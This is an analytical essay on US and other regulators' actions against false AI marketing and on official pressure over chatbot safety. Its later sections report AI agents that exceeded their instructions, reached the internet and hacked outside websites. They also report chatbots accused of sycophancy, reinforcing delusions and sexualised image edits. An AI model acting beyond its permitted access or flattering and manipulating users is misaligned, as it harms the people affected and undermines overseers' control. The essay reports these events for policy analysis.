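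Atleson warned that comparisons need their own proof, and suggested that companies make them perhaps to justify a higher price or to influence decisions about labour. The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies involved both a comparison and a claim about labour. Evolv sells AI-powered security scanners. Schools make up half its business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had its scanners. The company said the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70 percent.

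In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student with it. School officials then turned up the sensitivity and got false alarms half the time. Evolv later offered a more sensitive setting, but conceded that it would still miss some knives and might need extra staff. It also advised schools to install conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. Together with the extra staff, this made the system look a lot like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

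The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed, labour savings and use of AI. It also made the company offer certain school customers the chance to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, four months after Atleson's post. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Evolv said it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is a fair reading of a settlement about advertising, but the missed knife is still a reason for concern about the scanners' effectiveness.

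All five commissioners supported the deception charge, but the two Republicans disagreed about the cancellation offer. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the offer gave schools a right their contracts did not contain and released them from future payments. She considered this equivalent to a refund, which the Supreme Court had ruled out under Section 13(b) in *AMG*. Ferguson considered the offer a proper injunction because it stopped Evolv from continuing to profit from contracts it had won by misrepresentation. Holyoak answered that, on Ferguson's view, the FTC could also undo the purchase of an extended warranty by a car buyer who had been tricked into it, and she doubted the Supreme Court would agree. Evolv had accepted the term, so nobody litigated it.

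Air AI sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that it said would phone customers, sound human, remember everything and replace sales staff, "without having to be trained, managed, or motivated". According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), the software often could not place outbound calls, book appointments or take down an email address, and customers had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. DLA Piper, the law firm where Atleson now works, thought this might be the first consumer protection case about AI agents, meaning software that acts on its own, or about claims that AI can replace employees.

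The Air AI case also involved business opportunities. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company promised buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, guaranteed refunds, and then mostly failed to pay them. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. The alleged practices broke two binding rules, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule, as well as Section 5, so the agency could seek money much more easily than it could from Workado. In March 2026 the company and its owners settled for a judgment of $18 million. The FTC suspended nearly all of it because they could not pay, and collected $50,000. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities, which is probably the more serious penalty.

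### Knowing the risks

Atleson's question about foreseeable risks has the weakest match among the later cases. The closest AI-claim case involved IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for home security systems. The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had instead used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias, and for its claim that nobody could fool the system with a photograph.

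The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it relies on competent and reliable testing. The FTC received no public comments and voted 5-0 to finalize the order in January 2025.

This is still a case about advertising. The FTC accused IntelliVision of saying its software had no bias without knowing whether it misidentified some groups more than others. It did not accuse the company of failing to study the question. Under this theory, a competitor that sold an equally untested product and didn't mention bias would have done nothing wrong, even though Atleson had told sellers that they need to know about biased results before they launch.

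One FTC case comes closer to a duty to manage risks. In December 2023 the agency settled with the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition for surveillance in hundreds of stores without reasonable procedures to prevent harm to customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from such use for five years. Rite Aid used the system on its own customers and did not sell it, so the case is little guide to what a developer must find out before launch. On that question, the post went further than anything the agency has since established against an AI seller, and a cautious company would have learned the most from that part of it.

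### Products with no AI in them

Atleson's last question, whether the product uses AI at all, came up in a May 2026 case. The FTC charged CMG Media Corporation, known as Cox Media Group, and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The three companies told small businesses that an AI tool would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target local advertising, and that those people had consented. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports that, according to the complaints, there was no such tool, no voice data and no consent, and the companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

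The customers paid for eavesdropping that never took place. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying Cox Media Group with misleading sales material. The three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. DLA Piper points out that if the companies had fought the case, the agency would have had to use the slow Section 19 process to obtain any money.

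In a less extreme case, Growth Cave sold software that would supposedly "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course, but buyers had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and type the messages to customers. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the proposed orders bar the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to raise revenue or efficiency. The FTC had put almost the same sentence in the orders that ended the three business-opportunity cases from Khan's 2024 sweep. The clause has become standard, and it covers false claims about using AI as well as false claims about what the AI achieves.

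### How many cases, and under whom

| Company | Announced | FTC chair | Atleson's question | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Khan | Exaggeration | $193,000 |
| Evolv | November 2024 | Khan | Comparison | None, but some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision | December 2024 | Khan | Risks, loosely | None |
| Workado | April 2025 | Ferguson | Exaggeration | None |
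| Air AI | August 2025 | Ferguson | Comparison and exaggeration | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two others | May 2026 | Ferguson | Whether there is any AI | $930,000 together |

DLA Piper keeps the most careful running count of AI-washing cases. As of late May 2026, it listed thirteen since the start of 2024, with Air AI as the twelfth and "Active Listening" as the thirteenth. Four of the first twelve dated from 2025, but one of those, against accessiBe, a seller of website accessibility software, came on 3 January, while Khan was still in charge. About nine of the thirteen therefore date from her time and four from Ferguson's.

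The number of cases depends on what is counted. DLA Piper also describes Growth Cave as a case filed since April 2025, which is hard to fit between a twelfth case in August 2025 and a thirteenth in May 2026, so a total of fourteen is equally defensible. Atleson had already counted at least 13 by early August 2025, using a wider category that included other automated tools and went back to 2023. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a law firm blog post, counted "more than a dozen" in 2025 alone, which doesn't agree with DLA Piper's four by late August of that year. Some lists also include companies whose lies had little to do with AI. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists a case against Cleo AI among deceptive AI claims. The company used AI to decide how much cash to advance subscribers, but the case was about misleading them on the size and timing of the advances.

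By DLA Piper's count, the pace of enforcement slowed under Ferguson, though Fleischaker judged that enforcement had not softened. The agency kept the same theory, and the votes on Workado and Air AI were unanimous, although by March 2026 a unanimous vote meant two commissioners. Its justification for the cases changed. Khan had talked about protecting consumers and honest businesses from fraud, while Ferguson told the Senate in April 2026 that the cases encourage growth in the AI market by removing "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". The White House had told the FTC in July 2025 to drop theories that unduly burden AI innovation. Atleson presumed that this instruction did not cover ordinary false-advertising cases, and the Air AI suit a few weeks later suggests he was right.

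DLA Piper found that seven of the eight recent cases up to May 2026 involved claims made to business customers, usually small ones. State officials have also acted against this kind of claim. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI to hospitals, over its statements about the product's accuracy.

### The SEC's version

In December 2023 SEC chair Gary Gensler told an AI conference in Washington that companies should not "AI wash", and compared the practice to greenwashing, or exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. In a longer speech at Yale Law School in February 2024, he used Professor Harold Hill, the travelling con man in *The Music Man*, to illustrate how new technologies attract false claims as well as excitement. He said that a company raising money from the public has to tell the truth about its use of AI and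 have a reasonable basis for claims about its prospects. He also warned advisers and brokers not to say they were using an AI model when they were not.

Five weeks after the Yale speech, on 18 March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, had said that it used clients' data to make its AI smarter, so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". It had no such capability. The false statements appeared in its SEC filings, a press release and its website. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. It also found the firm had falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting (selling losing investments to reduce a client's tax bill) and had put an improper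 clause limiting its liability in its contracts.

The SEC found that Delphia and Global Predictions had broken the Marketing Rule and, unlike the FTC, it could fine them straight away. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

Delphia made false statements from 2019 to 2023, starting four years before either of Gensler's speeches, so his public warnings could not have deterred the firm. When SEC examiners privately raised the use of client data with Delphia in 2021, it corrected some of its statements but kept making others. Global Predictions made its false claims in 2023, also before the Yale speech and mostly or entirely before the December remarks.

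Gensler's quotation in the March press release repeats the Yale speech nearly word for word, including the lines about new technologies creating buzz among investors and about advisers who say they use an AI model when they do not. The SEC can't have investigated, negotiated and approved two settlements in the five weeks between the speech and the release, so Gensler was almost certainly describing cases he knew were coming. A listener who took the speech as a chance to clean up before anyone got into trouble would have misread it, but it still worked as a warning to other firms. In the same release, Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, extended the message to listed companies, telling them to remain vigilant about similar misstatements.

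Two later cases showed that the SEC's warnings applied to companies raising money as well as to investment advisers. In January 2025, in Gensler's last days as chair, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had been listed on Nasdaq. Presto had said that its voice assistant for drive-throughs removed the need for human order-takers, when people were helping with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. In April 2025, after Gensler had left, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' online purchases. According to the prosecutors, the real rate of automation was effectively zero, and contract workers overseas were typing in the orders. The alleged conduct was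 ordinary investor fraud, and criminal charges are a stronger threat than any speech about AI washing.

The SEC also applies quieter pressure through comment letters. Staff in its Division of Corporation Finance review listed companies' filings and send them questions and requests for changes. In June 2024 the division's director, Erik Gerding, said that staff would look at whether companies explain what they mean by AI, avoid boilerplate, and have a reasonable basis for their claims. Comment letters aren't binding, but companies normally answer them, and the SEC publishes the exchange after the review ends. Staff can be more precise in a letter than in a speech, for example by asking a company to explain what its "proprietary AI" does. The letter reaches the people who draft the filing, and they can fix a vague sentence without being accused of fraud.

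Since 2025 the SEC has continued to oppose false claims about AI but has shown little interest in new disclosure duties. Fleischaker reports that the agency's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, set up that year, made AI-related misrepresentation a priority. In December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' interests, recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's Republican chairman, was unenthusiastic, arguing that existing rules already make companies disclose what matters to investors and that the agency should not write a new requirement for each new technology.

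The committee had a point. A fraud case can catch a company that falsely says it uses AI, but not one that uses the term so loosely that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. The SEC currently deals with such vague claims mainly through staff comment letters.

### What the warnings added

All of these cases rested on law already in force, so none depended on a warning. In principle, the FTC could use its post as evidence that a seller should have known its claims were dishonest, which would help the agency obtain refunds under Section 19. But all eight companies in the table settled, so no judge in those cases had to decide how much weight to give a blog post as evidence.

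The dates also suggest that the warnings did little to deter the companies that became defendants. Ascend and the owner of FBA Machine began their schemes in 2021, DoNotPay's affected subscribers go back to the same year, and Rytr started selling its writing assistant that April. By the FTC's account, Air AI had been making false claims since at least February 2023, the month of Atleson's post, and continued through Operation AI Comply. FBA Machine's owner had run his scheme as Passive Scaling until buyers demanded refunds and sued. He relaunched it under the new name in 2023 and advertised "AI-powered" tools, a term the FTC had warned about.

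This evidence is lopsided because complaints leave out the companies that read the post and quietly dropped a claim, which are the ones a warning is supposed to reach.

The warnings probably had some value for companies with real products but sloppy evidence, such as Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado. They might honestly have believed that a good internal test or an impressive demonstration was enough to support a number in an advertisement. Atleson told them it was not enough if the number held only in some conditions. But he wrote little about what would be enough, and the law firm Kelley Drye considered his messages useful reminders, not new ones. The later complaints were more specific. A seller of an AI detector can learn more from the gap between the claimed "98 percent" accuracy and the alleged 53 percent, and from the allegation about academic training data, than from advice not to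 exaggerate.

The post was a better guide to the agency's priorities. Cooley had told its clients in 2023 that FTC investigations and lawsuits often follow new staff guidance, and they did after this post. Evolv disclosed in October 2023 that the FTC had asked about its marketing, and the next month the agency passed its blanket resolution for AI investigations. Atleson, who had told sellers to prove their comparisons with non-AI products, was later one of the two lead attorneys in the case against Evolv, which had not proved its comparisons.

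It is less clear that the post caused the cases. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2023 sellers of all kinds were mentioning AI in their advertisements. That rush would have produced both a worried blog post and, a year or two later, many complaints, even if the post had no influence on the complaints. The business-opportunity cases look to me like ones the FTC would have brought anyway, since it has long pursued such schemes whatever technology they advertise. Workado and Evolv are stronger evidence that the agency's agenda changed, because it had to decide that the accuracy of a text detector or a school scanner was worth its technologists' time.

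Publicity explains more of the SEC's record. Gensler's speeches came when the Delphia and Global Predictions cases must have been close to finished, and they prepared the press to see two small settlements as the start of a campaign. Without the phrase "AI washing", a $175,000 penalty against a San Francisco advisory firm would have interested few people outside the industry. The FTC similarly grouped an existing lawsuit, two new ones and two settlements under one name. This use of publicity is legitimate, because small penalties deter other companies only if they hear about them, and neither agency has the staff to sue every seller that exaggerates.

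The companies that build the most capable models are missing from the lists of AI-washing defendants. They have law firms to pass the warnings on and, unlike the founders of Air AI, a lot to lose. Some of the scrutiny of national AI advertising has come instead from the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory programme whose decisions, like the regulators' warnings, do not have the force of law. According to Fleischaker, it has objected to features advertised before release, demonstrations that show more than the product can reliably do, and productivity figures based on users' impressions instead of measurements. Atleson, writing as a private lawyer in 2025, named misleading demonstrations and specific productivity claims as likely FTC targets. So far the agency has brought its productivity cases against small sellers such as Air AI.

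## Regulatory pressure on chatbot safety

A company can obey a warning about exaggerated advertising by deleting a sentence from its website, but obeying a warning about how its chatbot treats users may require retraining a model, checking people's ages or removing a feature that keeps them coming back. Four episodes between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of whether officials' statements have changed how chatbots behave as well as how they are advertised. In most of them, the companies also faced lawsuits, bad press or new laws. The order of events and the differences between companies that received the same message help separate the effects of the statements from those of the other pressures.

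### A warning about misplaced trust

Atleson published *The Luring Test* on the FTC's business blog on 1 May 2023, nine weeks after his post on exaggerated claims. He opened with *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film in which a robot manipulates someone into freeing it, and argued that companies could use chatbots to manipulate people for commercial ends.

The FTC post gives several reasons why people trust chatbots more than they should. The software answers confidently even when it has invented the answer. People tend to assume machines are impartial. A chatbot that uses personal pronouns and emojis can also seem to understand its users and be on their side. Atleson called this "unearned human trust" and worried that companies would use it, deliberately or not, to push people into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work.

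His February post had been about deception, while this one relied mostly on the unfairness test. Atleson told companies to separate paid content clearly from the rest of a chatbot's answers and to let people know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. He also told them to plan for the ways others might foreseeably use their tools and to monitor what happened after release.

Atleson went furthest on staffing. Several large technology companies had recently cut their AI ethics teams, and he wrote that such cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC investigated. No general law requires a company to employ ethicists, so he was telling companies that a lawful staffing decision could count against them.

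The post named no company, set no deadline and asked for no reply. A company that kept an ethics team or added a disclosure because of the post had no reason to say so, which makes it hard to attribute any particular change to it. The practice it described continued. In September 2025, 28 months after the post, the FTC wrote that AI chatbots are generally designed to communicate "like a friend or confidant", and that this may lead children and teenagers in particular to trust them. By then more than 70% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, according to a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that Bloomberg reporter Metz cited.

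Those figures don't quite show that the post failed. Atleson had told companies to avoid exploiting the trust that companions create, not to stop building them, and he wrote nothing specific about children or suicide. But he described the problem early. Three years later, after the FTC had taken his post down, state attorneys general built lawsuits on a similar idea.

### Companion chatbots and children

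Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. The companies that run them came under pressure from several sources at the same time.

| Date | Officials | Companies, families and press |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Sewell Setzer III's family sues Character.AI, which restricts sexual chats with minors the same day |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies (25th) | Reuters reveals Meta's internal chatbot rules (14th); Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI (26th); Meta tightens its rules for teenagers (29th) |
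| September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to describe their safeguards (11th) | OpenAI announces parental controls (2nd) |
| October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law; US senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors (28th) | Meta announces parental controls; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general send a second letter (9th) | |
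| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI (14th) | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

Reuters obtained and reported on internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The first letter was a response to those revelations, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). The attorneys general sent it to thirteen recipients, from Apple, Google and Microsoft to small companion-app makers such as Chai AI and Nomi AI. They demanded policies to prevent chatbots from sexualising children. They also admitted that government had moved too slowly on social media, and ended with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

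Replika, which makes a companion app, sent a comment to the news site 404 Media (2025) within a day or so, while Meta did not immediately reply. Meta had removed the worst passages before the attorneys general wrote, after Reuters asked about them. Four days after the letter, it announced that it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or talk to them about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The letter may have hurried that change, but so may two weeks of news coverage, and Meta's actions don't show which did.

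The timing of OpenAI's changes is slightly more informative. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company the day after the letter, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and launched them at the end of September. The FTC's orders cannot have prompted the announcement, because they came nine days after it. The lawsuit is a more likely cause than the letter, because it concerned OpenAI's own product and a particular death, while the letter went to a dozen other recipients and focused on Meta.

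### The FTC's questions and Character.AI

The FTC's 6(b) orders only required the companies to answer questions, but these included how they approve characters and enforce their own age limits. A firm without good answers had an incentive to improve its practices before replying. There had also been some signs that a study was coming. According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for one, and federal, state and media interest had been growing.

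Character.AI provides the best evidence that official questions changed a product. On 29 October 2025, seven weeks after the orders, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and then less. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. In the announcement, which Boyle quotes, the company mentioned recent news reports and wrote that it had "received questions from regulators" about what teenagers might encounter. MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) also reports that the company cited regulators' questions and feedback.

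Companies rarely give regulators credit for a voluntary change, so the statement deserves some weight. But the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Metz that the company would eventually have made the change anyway. The two statements could both be true if regulators' questions affected the timing of the change more than the decision to make it. Both are also convenient, because a company under investigation benefits from appearing responsive, and a chief executive would rather present a retreat as part of a plan for products beyond chat.

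Other pressures on Character.AI were at least as strong. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes the Setzer case and a second suit by two Texas families, in which a chatbot had allegedly suggested that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. Earlier in October, journalists had found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. California had just enacted its chatbot law, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced their bill the day before the announcement. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that a year earlier the company had tightened its rules on the day the Setzer family sued.

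Seven companies received the FTC's orders, but only Character.AI responded that autumn by ending open-ended chat for minors, and it said it was going further than its peers. Meta, which received the same questions, announced that from early 2026 parents would be able to block all AI characters or particular ones and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed. The orders alone therefore don't explain Character.AI's ban. Conversations with invented characters were its main business, unlike Meta's or Google's, and families were blaming those conversations for deaths. The FTC's questions probably mattered more to a company in that position.

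The ban ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, according to guidance for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Children could still make videos and stories with the company's characters. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reported that at least 2 million of the company's roughly 12 million monthly users were children when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages, or what would happen to teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a character and suddenly lost it. She added that the features that foster dependence remained and also affect adults.

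It is also unclear whether the ban was a safety gain or a chilling effect. No law in force required it. Anand said of long, open-ended chats that "we don't know whether they're good or bad". If they harm many teenagers, official pressure helped remove a danger. If they harm few and entertain or comfort the rest, the company gave up a lawful product partly because it feared regulators and courts. Nobody had the evidence to settle this when Character.AI decided on the ban. Wu recommends threats under this kind of uncertainty, while Brito thinks that is when they are most likely to be mistaken.

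### From letters to lawsuits

The second letter, of 9 December 2025, was more ambitious, covering "sycophantic" and "delusional" output and its effect on users of any age. Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* lists the same thirteen recipients as in August. Inside Investigator reports that the attorneys general defined a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. They asked the companies to arrange meetings and commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

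According to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, the attorneys general demanded, among other things, that companies adopt policies on such outputs, notify users exposed to harmful ones, and "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The last demand concerns how a company organises itself, and it is hard to see which existing consumer law would require it. The legal theory was more conventional. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, explains that the attorneys general treated these outputs as "dark patterns", designs that trick or manipulate users, and relied on existing duties under state law, such as warning users of risks and not marketing defective products.

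The letter's definition of a delusional output covers content that is false or likely to mislead. Every chatbot sometimes makes false statements, so no company could comply fully, and the attorneys general would have to judge each company on its efforts. A careful developer could read the letter as a request for better testing, or as a reason to make its chatbot less warm with all users. The attorneys general asked companies to make commitments in meetings, and companies need not publish those commitments. Álvarez Ugarte says outsiders can rarely see the results of this kind of pressure.

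Lawsuits came later. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia did so in September. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust. Atleson had warned about manufactured trust in a non-binding post, and the states were now asking judges to rule on a similar claim. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

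In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. It told reporters that its age-specific protections were ahead of many competitors', and that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable complaint about being singled out, but OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the attorneys general to build a teenage version. Private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits against it. State legislators had also introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

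The suits make the earlier letters look less like a bluff, and the other recipients should take the next letter more seriously. But the number of attorneys general who sign a letter is a poor guide to how many will sue, because suing a large AI company takes far more resources than signing a joint letter. Forty-four attorneys general signed in August 2025, while nine states had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026. By contrast, 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over social media.

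The suits also show that a company can't count on voluntary changes to end its legal trouble. Character.AI had gone further than its competitors in making such changes, but its new chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating it. He blamed the company's failure on legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about litigation. Two years earlier, a licensing deal with Google had valued the company at $2.5 billion. Regulators were only one source of the legal costs, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to their letters. It does show that defending past conduct can be expensive even after a company has changed its product.

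### Grok and the images on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children.

On 5 January Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, announced that it had urgently contacted X and xAI about sexualised images made by Grok. It gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "appalling" the same day, and on 8 January the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This did not satisfy regulators, since subscribers could still make the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom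 opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one too, and X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Bonta sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January.

X restricted the product twice in under ten days, the second time after officials had rejected the first restriction as inadequate. That is much stronger evidence of regulatory influence than a change that follows a letter by several months. But X also faced furious press coverage and two national blocks at the time, and because the dates coincided on 14 January, it is impossible to say how much Bonta's announcement added. X also said that it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where they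 are illegal. This suggests that the law was a cause, since a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the block to those places.

These officials had stronger legal backing than the FTC usually has. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict access to its service. Sexualised images of children were also already illegal almost everywhere, so officials did not have to persuade X to accept a new norm. Vladeck thought that guidance works best when an industry already accepts the standard, and few standards are as settled as the ban on such images.

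Grok's output still did not always match the restrictions X had announced. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok sometimes produced sexualised images of people even after being told that they had not consented. Ofcom had welcomed the restrictions but kept its investigation open.

### Subpoenas after the developers' own incidents

The FTC privately opened an investigation of the leading AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and confirmed it on 30 September after the New York Post had reported it. By then the companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites.

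Several safety measures date from about the same time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the week of the FTC's confirmation, OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, the Associated Press reported. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the confirmation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

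The timing mostly suggests that these were not concessions to the FTC. OpenAI's delay and Amodei's appeal came before the investigation was publicly confirmed, and Anthropic attributed its suspension to what its own models had done. The agency was reacting to incidents that the companies had reported. The investigation may still have influenced the companies privately, because it had been under way for months and any company that knew of it would have had an extra reason for caution. Companies also have reasons not to mention a regulator when explaining their decisions, particularly when they are preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

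The pressure became compulsory on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare the companies' safety promises with their conduct, as it compared Workado's advertised accuracy with test results. Such a deception case would punish the companies that promise most. A developer could reduce its exposure by making vaguer safety commitments without changing its models.

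The demands create a similar problem for disclosure. If staff write a frank account of an incident, the FTC may later request it, and a company that publishes such accounts may invite an investigation. But days before the subpoenas, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. An announcement by a presidential task force doesn't by itself create a legal duty for private companies. The companies therefore had an informal instruction to report more and a formal demand that made reporting riskier, and Ferguson had a leading role in both.

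OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) treats this as support for the warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands but named only Anthropic, so investors learned about its exposure but not that of the other companies.

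Anthropic said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. Companies selling shares list many risks, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic plans a redesign. But it does mean that Anthropic thinks a consumer-protection case could realistically lead it to change its models.

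## What has been measured about compliance and chilling effects

The cases of Character.AI, X and OpenAI show that a product can change soon after officials speak, but not how many companies respond to a warning or how many of those change only their wording. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly by comparing what listed companies publish about AI with what those companies do. Few of these researchers were studying warnings, so their results are indirect evidence.

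### Four responses to one warning

Suppose a company advertises its AI text detector as 98% accurate, but the figure holds only for student essays. After reading an FTC warning, the company could retrain the detector until it does as well on other kinds of writing. It could leave the detector alone and limit the claim to student essays. It could drop the number from its ads and call the product "industry-leading", or have its sales staff quote the number by phone. Or its lawyers could stop it from publishing any accuracy figures, including sound ones for its other products.

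| Outcome | What happens to the claim | What happens to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | It becomes true | It improves until it matches the claim |
| Reworded claim | It shrinks until it is true | Nothing |
| Vaguer or less visible claim | Nobody outside can check it any more | Nothing |
| Loss of lawful activity | A true claim disappears | Nothing, or the company withdraws a lawful product |

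Rewording the claim also counts as compliance under a law against deception, because the law forbids claiming a false figure but not selling a weak detector. Buyers are then better informed. But if the warning concerned a chatbot that harms its users, changing only the company's wording would not remove the harm.

Separating the four outcomes takes evidence about both the claim and the product, and most studies have only part of it. Counting accuracy figures in advertisements can't distinguish a vaguer claim from the loss of an honest one, because the number disappears in both cases. Researchers who only test the detectors can't tell whether a company reworded its claim or did nothing.

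### Why the cause is hard to isolate

To show that a warning changed companies' behaviour, a researcher needs to estimate what the same companies would have done without it, normally by looking at similar companies that did not receive it. Atleson put his 2023 post on a public website, and law firms sent it to their clients within days, so researchers cannot reliably identify a group of AI sellers that had not been warned.

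Without a comparison group, researchers can only compare companies before and after a regulator's statement, and many other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT came out three months before Atleson's post. Companies then bought AI tools, investors asked about them, and shareholders' lawyers looked for exaggerated claims about AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, weeks before SEC chair Gary Gensler first warned about AI washing.

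A before-and-after comparison can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 companies advertise AI products in the year before a warning, and 300 of them make false claims. The next year, 2,000 companies advertise AI products and 400 make false claims. A critic could call the warning a failure because the number of offenders rose by a third, while the agency could call it a success because the rate fell from 30% to 20%. Both could be wrong, because the newcomers may include many large companies with careful lawyers, whose arrival would have lowered the rate even without the warning.

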